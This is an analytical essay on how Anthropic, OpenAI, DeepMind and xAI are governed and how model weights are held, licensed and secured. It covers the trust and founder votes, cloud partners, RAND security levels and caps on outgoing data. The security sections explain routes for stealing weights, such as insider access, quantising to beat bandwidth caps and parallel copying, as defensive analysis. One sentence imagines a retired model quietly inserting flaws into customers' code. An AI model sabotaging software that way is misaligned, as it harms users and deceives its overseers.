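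When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it also created a board seat for recent investors to fill, so that their views would be represented "into the future". Investors still had that seat in October 2026, when Yasmin Razavi held it, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. After the listing, all the seats outside the trust's control went to the general vote. Anthropic thus raised more money than ever before while removing the only board seat that outside investors could fill without the founders' agreement.

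### Selling the company

Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where a merger normally needs the approval of the board and then of the shareholders. The four directors elected by the trust can block a merger at the board vote, and the founders can block it at the shareholder vote. A bidder could bypass the board with a tender offer, buying shares directly from their owners, but would end up with at most 49.9% of the general vote. Anthropic warns that its structure could make an unwanted merger or tender offer harder, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

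This is an effective defence against the takeovers that cause what Hart and Zingales call "amoral drift". But it depends on the founders, who could agree to a sale that most Class A holders opposed. The trust's directors would then be the only obstacle.

### Changing the trust

In its 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic called the trust an experiment and described "failsafe" provisions that would let sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majorities would rise as the trust gained power.

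Outsiders could not tell how much power that gave the trust. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized Anthropic for not publishing the details or showing that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Fried and Reiter also thought a supermajority of investors could end the trust, according to Fortune (2026). But loops found no such power in the charter that applied just before the listing. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required supermajorities of several classes and the trust's own consent. Any way of overruling the trustees therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

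Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that the founders, acting with the employees, can overrule the trust. If he is right, Anthropic has answered the old objection that outside investors could abolish the trust, but the people who can overrule the trust now include the executives it is supposed to oversee.

### Removing the chief executive

The trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly. According to NDTV Profit, it can only elect and remove directors, who can then dismiss him. If the trustees decided that he was about to release a dangerous model, they would first have to persuade their four directors to act. They could replace a director who refused and try again, but this would give the founders time to respond.

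They would also need all four votes if the three directors elected by the general vote supported Amodei. In early October one of the trust's seats was vacant, and the charter at the time let the chief executive break ties. Three directors who wanted to remove Amodei could therefore have lost to three who didn't, with Amodei casting the deciding vote. The trust had the right to elect a majority of the board, but it wouldn't have that majority until it filled the vacant seat.

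Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, was less sure than Israel that the company could avoid a crisis like OpenAI's. In *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, she told TheWrap that she could see one happening there. Anthropic's employees could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did, and they may also have votes that help the founders overrule the trustees.

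### When the founders leave

A founder can lose their place in Founder LLC by leaving the company, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause, according to The Straits Times. If fewer than three founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins. When it ends, Anthropic redeems the Class F and Class E shares for nothing, International Business Times reports. The full process takes 540 days from the departure that leaves only two founders.

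Class A holders would then elect the three directors who don't answer to the trust. The board would split into three groups serving three-year terms, with one group up for election each year, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. This would slow a hostile bidder, who in any case could not win the trust's four seats.

The trust would keep those seats and would no longer face a founders' majority on everything else, so its power over the company would be greatest after the founders had gone. This plan makes sense if the founders are the best guardians of the mission and their successors are the main risk. But the founders will probably still be in charge if the most dangerous models arrive in the next few years.

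### Protection from shareholders or from everyone

Anthropic defends the trust on the ground that the company's work could harm people outside it. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors may consider those people's interests, but normally only shareholders can elect or remove directors. The company wanted trustees with no financial stake to give directors a reason to consider the public, for instance by rewarding leaders who evaluate models carefully rather than rush to be first.

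The founders' share goes further by removing the threat that shareholders will vote out directors who delay a profitable model. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe, and said "we will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The share structure makes his promise to resist business pressure more credible than it would be at a company with ordinary shares.

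Keeping control apparently cost Anthropic's founders little. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that the company's status as a public benefit corporation might lead some investors to pay less for its shares. Anthropic went on to sell more shares than planned, at a price above its announced range of $70 to $78. Investors have accepted similar terms elsewhere. Almost half of the American technology companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that, since 1980, such companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed slightly. These figures don't show that founder control improves returns, because founders with the most promising companies are in the best position to demand it.

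But shareholders sometimes push for more safety, and a founder with enough votes to ignore demands for profit can ignore those demands too. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. For years, activist shareholders tried to raise children's safety at the company's annual meetings, and Meta resisted. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue.

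Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* objects that as few as four people can control Anthropic's general vote. Those four would also bear little of the financial cost of a mistake. If they give away 80% of their ordinary shares as pledged, the seven founders will together own about 4.5% of Class A. Defenders can cite the same figure, since people who have given away most of their wealth have less reason to chase profit. They can make the same argument about employees, who get more Class E votes by pledging more shares to charity. But although giving money away shows that someone isn't greedy, it isn't evidence that they can tell when their own model is too dangerous.

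The trust elects most of Anthropic's board, so outsiders have some check on the founders. But few other bodies can reinforce that check. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has no charity above it for attorneys general to supervise. The trustees' expertise has also changed. In 2023 they included Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI alignment, and Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND. Of the original five, only Shah remains. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees who can't assess a model's risks themselves will depend on what the company's staff tell them.

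A dispute between the trustees and the founders would be better evidence of whether Anthropic's trust works than its written terms are. If the trustees replaced a director against the founders' wishes and the founders accepted it, the trust's defenders would have good evidence that it works. The critics would have been right if the founders instead gathered employees' votes to change the trust.

### What compute contracts decide

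None of these votes can cancel what Anthropic owes its suppliers, whose contracts determine when it can draw some of its funding and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner rightly adds that having such rights isn't evidence that a supplier has used them to pressure the company.

The listing let Anthropic collect part of the money from two of these deals without meeting their conditions. Google had agreed to provide up to another $20 billion if Anthropic met certain conditions, and AMD, a chip designer, had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as Anthropic deployed AMD's chips. In November Google bought $10 billion of shares and AMD bought $2.5 billion. Both purchases counted towards those commitments, so Anthropic can draw $12.5 billion less later. That sum would pay for about two months of the compute bills due in the first year.

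Those bills will grow from about $70 billion in the first year to an average of $116 billion a year after that through 2030. Anthropic can cancel some of these contracts, but its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was only $68 billion at an annual rate. The directors will need revenue to grow quickly or investors to provide more money, regardless of who elects them.

This pressure affects some safety decisions much more than others. If the board stopped training of a new model for six months, Anthropic would still pay for the chips, but it could use some of them to serve customers. Since the company is short of compute, it might sell more of its existing models during the pause. If the board instead withdrew a model that customers rely on, the company would lose sales at once and its bills would stay the same.

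Compute contracts therefore constrain Anthropic most when the danger is in a product it already sells. They also give it a reason to keep training, because customers may leave for a competitor's better model if a pause lasts too long. The contracts don't force Anthropic to release any particular model, but they make caution more expensive for every future board. In 2023 the trust had a right to be notified of certain major actions, which is weaker than a right to veto them. Directors can thus sign contracts running to 2045 that limit what later trustees can realistically insist on.

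### DeepMind's bid for independence

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board, but it never published the members' names. After the sale, DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure. In May 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that they had considered a structure used by nonprofit groups, because they believed that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build.

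Google ended the talks that spring without giving DeepMind legal independence. The newspaper reported that a council made up mostly of Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work. Two years later, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research team, to form Google DeepMind.

DeepMind's founders had little to bargain with. Google already owned the company and its technology, and DeepMind relied on its parent's money. DeepMind disclosed in its 2019 accounts that its parent had written off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. The researchers could threaten to leave, but they would have needed someone else to supply the money and the chips. In Hart's terms, Google had bought the right to decide whatever the sale agreement left open, including how much independence DeepMind should have.

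Anthropic's founders negotiated earlier and put an early version of the trust in their first investment documents in 2021, so every later investor knew about it before investing. But setting terms in advance isn't enough, since OpenAI did so too and later gave up many of them. Anthropic also had the advantage that several rich companies wanted to invest in it and none of them owned it. Its founders had already left one company over their vision of AI safety, which made it easier to believe that they would refuse a bad offer.

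Because Google owns DeepMind, DeepMind doesn't have to raise money from outside investors, and it can survive a bad year if Google is willing to pay for it. Google can also remove DeepMind's leaders if they become reckless, which no outside shareholder can do to Anthropic's founders. But if DeepMind's leaders want to hold back a model that Google considers safe and profitable, they can only try to persuade Google.

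### xAI inside SpaceX

Elon Musk took the opposite route and put his AI company inside another company he already controlled. He founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, with a stated duty to consider the public as well as shareholders. xAI had dropped that status by May 2024, CNBC reported the following year. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI, alleging that it had abandoned its mission.

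Musk later merged xAI into SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026, and the banks then sold extra shares, bringing the total to $85.7 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). SpaceX's two classes of shares concentrate voting power in Musk, who is also chief executive. The Straits Times contrasts this with Anthropic, where Amodei shares the founders' vote with six other people.

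The merger with SpaceX gives xAI more sources of money. SpaceX can sell shares to people who want to own a rocket company, and it can rent computers to xAI's competitors, including Anthropic. The rental income lets Musk profit from AI even if customers prefer other companies' models to Grok. In principle, it could also make it easier for him to delay a dangerous model.

Musk can delay a release or go ahead with it without anyone else's agreement. At Anthropic, a founder who wants to take a risk must persuade three others to use Class F, and faces a board whose majority the founders didn't elect. SpaceX has no counterpart to Anthropic's trust. A public that trusted Musk's judgement might prefer this arrangement because he can act quickly, but it would have little protection if it was wrong about him.

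### Which threats each structure answers

| Threat | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile shareholders | strong protection, since Class A can't outvote Class F or elect the trust's directors | indirect, since investors own shares in the parent rather than the laboratory | strong protection while Musk keeps his votes |
| A parent company | no parent, and partners hold non-voting shares | none | the parent is Musk's own company |
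| Creditors and suppliers | cash for now, but large fixed bills later | the parent's wealth | SpaceX's other businesses and its access to investors |
| The founders themselves | a trust that elects most directors, but that founders and employees may be able to overrule | the parent can dismiss them | very little |

Anthropic's founders have therefore shown that a company can raise enormous sums without giving funders votes. They have done less to protect the company from its own commitments to suppliers. The simplest remedy would be to give the trust a veto over compute contracts that exceed a certain size or that Anthropic can't cancel. The trustees could use it to make sure the company always had enough cash to withdraw a major product for a year. The veto would slow some deals, and Anthropic might lose scarce chips to a competitor that could sign faster.

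## Who holds the copies: weights, backups and code

If the OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's trustees got their company to withdraw a model permanently, the company could delete the weights from its own machines, but other companies might still have copies on cloud servers, in backups or under a licence. Whether the withdrawal worked would depend on what those companies could do with their copies.

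### Owning, licensing, hosting and continuing

The owner of a model has the legal right to decide who may copy and use it. Lawyers are unsure whether copyright covers weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so developers rely heavily on contracts and trade-secret law. Trade-secret law protects information only while its owner takes reasonable care to keep it secret. A licensee may use the model on terms agreed with the owner, and may or may not receive a copy. A host stores and runs the weights on its own machines for someone else, and needs a licence to use them for its own purposes.

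To continue developing a model, a company needs the training code, data, compute and people who know the methods, as well as the finished weights. The table shows what each kind of holder could usually do, though a contract can change most entries. The last row assumes that the company has the necessary rights.

| | If the developer fails | If someone buys it | If it wants to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
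| Owner | can sell the model to pay its debts | passes its rights to the buyer | can delete its own copies and refuse new licences |
| Licensee with a copy | can usually use the model until the licence ends | usually keeps its licence | can keep running the model |
| Host without a licence | has the files but no right to use them | runs the model for the new owner | must stop running it, though it physically could go on |
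| Company able to continue the work | can build a successor | can compete with the buyer | can build a successor anyway |

A developer that wants its model shut down can go to court if a host keeps running it, but has no such remedy against a licensee that is using its copy as the licence allows.

### What cloud partners received

The most detailed evidence comes from the FTC staff study of January 2025, which drew on internal documents from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic up to September 2024. At least two of the three partnerships it examined gave the cloud company access to some of the developer's models, training methods or source code, and in some cases the right to test or sell them.

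The cloud companies wanted to learn how to build such models themselves. One described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. Another document listed "pretraining algorithmic insights" among what the partners might share. One of the five companies described a risk of cloud partners "cloning" the developers' research.

In at least one partnership, employees of one company could join teams at the other and spend most of their time there. A company in the study called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. They could also learn which approaches had failed, something the source code alone might not show.

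At least one cloud company had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. This is called distillation, and developers try to stop outsiders from doing it. A model trained this way could keep some of the original's abilities after the licence to the original ends.

Another term effectively barred at least one developer from launching a new model on its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud, or from reserving a substantially better model for its direct customers. Such a term doesn't force a developer to release anything. But a developer that wanted to try a risky model for a month on its own service, where it could watch for misuse, would have to offer the model through its partner at the same time, unless the contract made an exception for trials.

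FTC staff removed company names, discount sizes and many details of the terms, because the law protects confidential business information. Readers therefore can't tell which cloud company planned to train on its partner's outputs or which developer had promised simultaneous releases, and they can't assume that any one cloud company had all of these rights.

Holyoak accepted that the study gave a more detailed picture of the partnerships than was available before. She suggested that the agency might later examine whether the companies' contracts contain terms that restrict free speech in consumer products. Ferguson thought the study too narrow to support broad conclusions, and said that people should skip the section on possible effects or read it "with tremendous skepticism", according to Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC report on AI sector illuminates future enforcement*. These objections concern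 the partnerships' possible effects, so they do little to undermine the findings about code and staff, which come from the companies' own documents. But they are a good reason not to assume that cloud companies used all the information they could see. In a post about the study, FTC staff left open how the cloud companies share information among their AI, investment and cloud teams.

Musk's lawsuit has since filled some of the gaps. The 36-page contract that Microsoft and OpenAI signed in 2019 became public as a trial exhibit, according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9* (2026) reports that Microsoft obtained the right to place 20 full-time employees at OpenAI and, in future, one for every ten people OpenAI employs.

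Since the study, OpenAI has gained the right to sell its products through any cloud, and Microsoft has begun to host Claude. Both changes will probably put model weights in more companies' data centres.

### Could Microsoft have continued without OpenAI?

In November 2023, during the crisis over Altman's dismissal, Nadella told an interviewer that Microsoft had all the rights it needed to continue the work if OpenAI disappeared. "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data," he said, according to the FTC.

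He had a reason to sound confident. In court, he was asked about another remark from that time, that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". He said he had been trying to tell customers that they could count on Microsoft, according to The American Bazaar, and that the phrase described the technology, according to Courthouse News. But the claim that Microsoft could continue alone is specific enough to test.

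Microsoft had extensive rights, including an exclusive licence and access to OpenAI's "know-how". The main gap was AGI, which the licence did not cover until 2025. According to OpenAI, Microsoft's longer-lasting rights under the October 2025 agreement cover model weights, model architecture, and the code for running and fine-tuning models (adjusting a trained model for particular uses). Its rights to confidential research methods end sooner, by 2030 at the latest. OpenAI did not list the code or data for training a model from scratch among the longer-lasting rights. In 2031, Microsoft might therefore be able to run and adjust OpenAI's models but have no right to use OpenAI's methods to train their successor.

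OpenAI's definition of research also includes models intended only for internal use. Microsoft could therefore have rights for several years to a model that OpenAI judged too dangerous to release, unless the 2026 amendment changed this. OpenAI did not specify in its announcement whether Microsoft could sell such a model. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone had declared AGI, a limit on computing power would apply, but OpenAI described that limit as significantly above the size of the systems that train today's leading models.

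Microsoft also had the compute. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, so it diverted scarce machines from its own AI teams to OpenAI. If OpenAI had disappeared, Microsoft could have taken those machines back.

Nadella's claim about data is harder to check. Microsoft had plenty of its own data from its search engine and other products, and he did not specify whether he meant that data or OpenAI's training data. The FTC's anonymised findings don't establish whether Microsoft could copy OpenAI's training data.

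Microsoft's claim to already have the people was its weakest. Most of those who knew how to build OpenAI's models worked for OpenAI, and Nadella testified that Microsoft had been "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development". On the weekend after Altman's dismissal, Microsoft prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI, that could employ OpenAI's staff. GeekWire reports that Microsoft put the cost of absorbing them at roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the shares OpenAI had promised them. That was almost twice the $13 billion Microsoft had agreed to invest in OpenAI. In a later interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, after Microsoft had hired several prominent researchers, Nadella said that its world-class team was still "beginning to be assembled".

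So Microsoft could probably have kept selling OpenAI's existing models, which was the reassurance its customers wanted. To build the next model without a long delay, it needed OpenAI's researchers to accept its job offer.

OpenAI would also have had trouble shutting down its for-profit arm against Microsoft's wishes. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 listed a merger or dissolution among the "Major Decisions" that needed approval from investors who had contributed a majority of the money, according to GeekWire. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, but it had contributed 85% of the money and could therefore veto a dissolution.

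### Are a cloud company's staff insiders?

Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's technology, but a cloud company that only hosts a model is supposed to run the weights without taking them. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic could not ensure this and was probably breaking its own security policy.

Anthropic had promised that models needing its ASL-3 protections, which it reserves for more dangerous systems, would be well protected against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, meaning those with access to the systems that process model weights.

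Habryka's argument was that:

1. Customers can use Claude in many Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud regions, so its weights are probably in many of their ordinary data centres.
2. A senior executive at one of those companies could give its own espionage team physical access to the machines.
3. A competent team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights.
4. Anthropic had promised to resist corporate espionage teams, and had made no exception for those of its partners.

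He guessed there was about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk in the next year. He didn't consider Anthropic's arrangements especially reckless, but he thought a company should keep its written commitments.

Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied the same ASL-3 protections to cloud environments as elsewhere, without exceptions. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships. Habryka reports that Clinton later referred him to a 14 May 2025 change that removed sophisticated insiders from the policy's scope.

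Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, agreed that this change excluded the attack Habryka described. He thought it natural to group everyone with authorised access, whoever employs them, because they are hard to defend against for similar reasons. He also doubted that cloud executives would order a theft, and said his main concern with models at this level was terrorists, acting alone or in small groups.

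Habryka objected that this definition would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, when he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky answered that he had meant people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and that he didn't believe thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had such access. He did not know why the policy instead referred to the systems that process weights.

Karnofsky's answer makes the exception smaller, but it also weakens his defence of the policy. By his definition, a data-centre manager who can reach the machines but has no permission to see the weights is not a sophisticated insider. If she helped a corporate espionage team, Anthropic's promise to resist such teams would therefore still apply. Karnofsky guessed that people in her position would find it quite difficult to extract the weights, but said he was not personally confident of this.

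Another participant was more confident, writing that Amazon designed its Nitro system so that no Amazon employee, however senior, can access customers' data, and that the security firm NCC Group found no gaps that would undermine this claim. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections.

Habryka seems right about the wording, since few readers would take a company's "insiders" to include its suppliers' employees. Karnofsky is more convincing about motive. Amazon owns part of Anthropic and earns money by selling Claude, and it would lose the trust of its other cloud customers if it stole from Anthropic. An outsider who takes over a cloud employee's account has much less to lose. One commenter pointed out that criminal groups typically break in by taking over such accounts, so a broad exception for insiders can also weaken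 protection against outsiders.

### Running a model that the host can't read

Better technology could make it less important who counts as an insider. With confidential computing, a host can run a model whose weights its staff can't read:

1. The developer encrypts the weights, sends them to the host and keeps the key.
2. A chip in the host's data centre sets up a protected area and signs a record of the software running there.
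3. The developer checks the record and sends the key only if it approves of the software.
4. The chip decrypts the weights inside the protected area and lets out only the model's answers.

The host's staff can copy or back up the encrypted files, but the copies are useless without the key. The developer can also withdraw a model by refusing to issue keys the next time the machines restart.

Habryka cites an Anthropic paper on how data centres could achieve this, and infers that the ones Anthropic was using did not yet meet the paper's recommendations. That is plausible, but a company might also publish a design it had already partly adopted. Outsiders can't check, because Clinton has said nothing about specific partnerships.

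Even a complete system would protect the weights only partly, because the chip has to decrypt them to use them. Someone who can open the machine may find a way to read the weights or forge the chip's signature, and the developer must also trust the chip's manufacturer. Homomorphic encryption keeps the weights encrypted during the calculation, but it is far too slow for frontier models. Neither technique would stop a licensee from using weights its contract entitles it to use, or stop a host from turning off the machines.

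### When a developer fails

Encryption also creates a risk, because if a developer collapses and nobody can find the key, every encrypted backup becomes useless. Buyers of ordinary software have long dealt with a similar problem through source-code escrow. The supplier deposits its code with an independent agent, who hands it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product.

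To let a customer keep using a frontier model, the escrow agent would need the weights, the decryption key and the code that runs the model. A customer that wanted to continue developing the model would also need the training code, the data and recent checkpoints. The developer would have to update the deposit with every new version, and the customer would still lack the developer's researchers.

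The deposit would be a target for thieves. A developer could reduce this risk by dividing the key among five people so that any three could reconstruct it. Those people would hold what Hart calls the residual control right in any case the escrow contract didn't cover. Escrow agreements are usually confidential, so outsiders often can't tell whether a large customer has one.

Lenders may also have a claim through a lien, which lets them take and sell particular property if the borrower doesn't repay. In Anthropic's $63 billion chip deal, Broadcom's guarantee depends on what the equipment sells for, which suggests that the lenders are relying on the chips as collateral. Taking the chips would not give them a right to the weights, but someone would have to make sure no readable copy remained on the machines.

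A lien on the model itself would be more dangerous, because the lender would want to sell the weights to whoever paid most. But weights are poor security for a long loan. If a lender could sell a model for $10 billion today, and its price halved every six months as better models appeared, it would sell for only $625 million after two years. Training methods might keep their value for longer, but some of that knowledge is in researchers' memories, where a lender can't repossess it.

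If an American developer went bankrupt, the law would generally stop creditors from seizing its property while it reorganised or looked for buyers, so a cloud company with unpaid bills could not simply keep the weights as payment. The developer's managers, or a trustee replacing them, would have to look after the creditors' interests and could sell the weights and code with the court's approval. The government can block some foreign buyers on national security grounds, but an American company with weak safeguards might make the best offer. OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's trust would have little say, because they exercise their power through shares and shareholders rank behind creditors.

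Licensees have more protection. Section 365(n) of the US Bankruptcy Code generally allows a company that has licensed patents, copyrights or trade secrets to keep using them for the rest of the licence, provided it keeps paying any royalties. If OpenAI failed in 2027, Microsoft could probably go on using the models it already had until its licence ended in 2032, even if OpenAI's new owner objected, but Microsoft could not demand improvements or new models. The same section protects a licensee's right to collect material from an escrow agent if their agreement provides for it. A business that only sends questions to a model over the internet usually has a service contract, so it would have no copy of the model to use if the new owner closed the service.

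### Keeping retired models

Developers must also decide what to do with models they no longer offer. Storing them is cheap. A two-terabyte model costs roughly $550 a year at a typical cloud price of about $23 per terabyte per month.

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included the attachment some users feel to particular models, the value of old models for research, and the possibility that models have interests of their own. An archive would also help investigators. If someone discovered in 2028 that a retired model had been inserting a subtle flaw into customers' software, researchers could run the model again to find out when it did so.

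Every archived copy needs protection. Anthropic's promise to keep the weights of released models would apply even if it withdrew a model because it was dangerous. An encrypted, offline copy is much easier to guard than one that serves customers from data centres around the world, but it can still be stolen or leaked.

The promise is also weakest when a company fails. A buyer who acquired Anthropic's models in bankruptcy might delete the archive to avoid having to guard it, or start selling an old model again without Anthropic's safeguards.

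## Whether commercial interest pays for enough security

How much protection an AI model needs depends on who wants to steal it, whether it is archived on an encrypted disk or running in a partner's data centre. Defences that stop a hobbyist may not slow down a foreign intelligence service. AI companies long lacked a shared way to describe this difference, so each security team decided for itself what counted as strong protection.

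### RAND's five levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) proposed a five-level security scale. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking a password to bribing an employee or staging an armed break-in. They estimated which attackers could carry out each one. A system reaches a level if it can probably stop the attackers at that level, and each level includes all the security measures of the levels below it.

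| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | professional hackers making a moderate effort | weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside reviews |
| SL3 | crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of defence |
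| SL4 | most ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies | limits on outgoing data built into the hardware, four layers |
| SL5 | most top-priority operations by the most capable states | weights stored on a network cut off from the outside world, eight layers |

The same country can be the attacker at both SL4 and SL5, depending on how badly it wants the model. A leading state can run more than 100 operations a year of the kind that SL4 should stop, but only a handful of the kind that call for SL5.

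A company can't make up for weak security in one place with strong security in another. If it keeps the weights encrypted in a guarded building but has forgotten a second copy on an ordinary server, a thief will take that copy. A company can therefore have some SL4 measures and still rate no higher than SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, points out that Anthropic allows only approved software to run on its devices, which is an SL4 measure, but rates the leading companies at roughly SL3 overall.

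RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from the national security agencies.

Two RAND reports from August 2026 make the scale easier to put into practice. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* lists 262 controls for reaching SL3, adapted from a standard US government catalogue. The controls address 31 highly feasible methods of attack, and RAND thinks a company could introduce them in stages over six to 12 months.

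RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is a design for SL5 buildings that run finished models. They would use data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that the most important components work as intended. RAND says companies could build them now with proven technology, which is a large change from 2024. But the buildings would have little connection to the outside world, their software would stay fixed, and very few people could go inside. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and trials. They would suit a model that advises a military command much better than one that browses the web for millions of customers and gets an update every few weeks. They also wouldn't protect the clusters where researchers train the next model.

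### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. It cited two people familiar with the matter for the rating, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. Outsiders therefore can't check how the assessors reached their conclusion.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to The Free Press Journal (2026). Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser and one of the experts RAND consulted for its scale, said that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Although the finding's main sources are anonymous, it is probably about right, because *Closing the AI Security Gap* reached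 nearly the same rating months earlier.

Anthropic replied that defending the most powerful models against states is a matter of national security and needs more investment and cooperation with government. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, according to Protothema. Neither company disputed the rating in its reported reply. According to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, the Financial Times report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

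The rating matters more now that the models are more valuable to spies. Two days before the report, the US National Security Agency warned that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though not an immediate or widespread one. A state that stole a model capable of such discoveries could use it to look for more and keep them secret.

Anthropic had already conceded much of this in its August risk report. A security blogger's analysis of that report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), confirms that the company's protections are still not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that use newly discovered software flaws. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, could currently stop those attackers. It listed ten controls on its model weights but blacked out its caveats on six of them, without indicating which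 six.

Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder. Its compute is spread over a growing number of suppliers, some with less mature security than others. Using several suppliers stops any one of them from dictating terms to Anthropic, but it also gives thieves more places to attack. Attackers are getting better tools faster than defenders can adapt. And as the company makes it harder to copy Claude through distillation or to use it anonymously, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

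### What a cap on outgoing data costs

Because model weights are large files, defenders can slow their theft by limiting how fast data leaves the systems that hold them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes early limits of this kind. The company hoped eventually to make them tight enough that an intruder would struggle to get a model out before someone noticed.

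The time a file takes to leave is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. A one-terabyte model is 8 trillion bits, so at 10 gigabits per second it leaves in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. At 10 megabits per second it takes about nine days. The same cap slows down everyone else's files too:

| Limit on outgoing data | One-terabyte model | 100-gigabyte research file |
|---|---|---|
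| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 22 hours |

Customers might not notice the caps, because text takes up little data. Even the tightest cap in the table would let out about 400 answers of 500 words every second. Researchers who move results between clusters would notice, and so would engineers who have to copy a new model to three different clouds. If each copy took nine days, a company would soon start granting exceptions, and a thief would look for those. In 2025 Anthropic listed "exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the things it still had to reduce.

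A thief has other ways to beat the cap. Storing each weight in four bits rather than 16 shrinks the file to a quarter of its size and cuts the transfer time to a little over two days, though it makes the model somewhat worse. If the limit applies separately to each of 100 machines and the thief controls them all, copying out the full model takes 2.2 hours. An intruder who controls the software that enforces the limit can switch it off, which is why SL4 puts the limit in hardware. Anthropic's limits worked at the network level. Even when a cap holds, a nine-day delay helps only if the company notices the theft within that time.

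RAND's experts argued heatedly about such caps. Some called them an extremely useful defence that would barely affect legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to that work. Both could be right, but about different clusters. A cluster used only to serve customers can work under a tight limit, while one where hundreds of researchers run experiments probably can't.

By August 2026 Anthropic had gone further and set its computing clusters to block all unapproved outgoing traffic, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). But no cap protects a training method that someone can pass on in conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate five-level scale for protecting methods, based mainly on dividing up knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the top two levels,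 a company might have to move researchers into isolated buildings, vet them intensively, and restrict their travel and remote work. These measures would burden research much more than slow file transfers.

### What the developers promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all promise stronger security as their models become more dangerous. The table lists the main terms of the policies they published in 2025, and the last column shows Anthropic's 2026 change.

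| Developer | What it promises | What depends on rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | protection against most attackers for models that might help people with basic training make weapons of mass destruction | since February 2026, the strictest measures are recommendations for the whole industry |
| OpenAI | extra safeguards during development for models that reach, or should soon reach, "Critical" capability | it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
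| Google DeepMind | recommended levels from SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do | whether it adopts them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |

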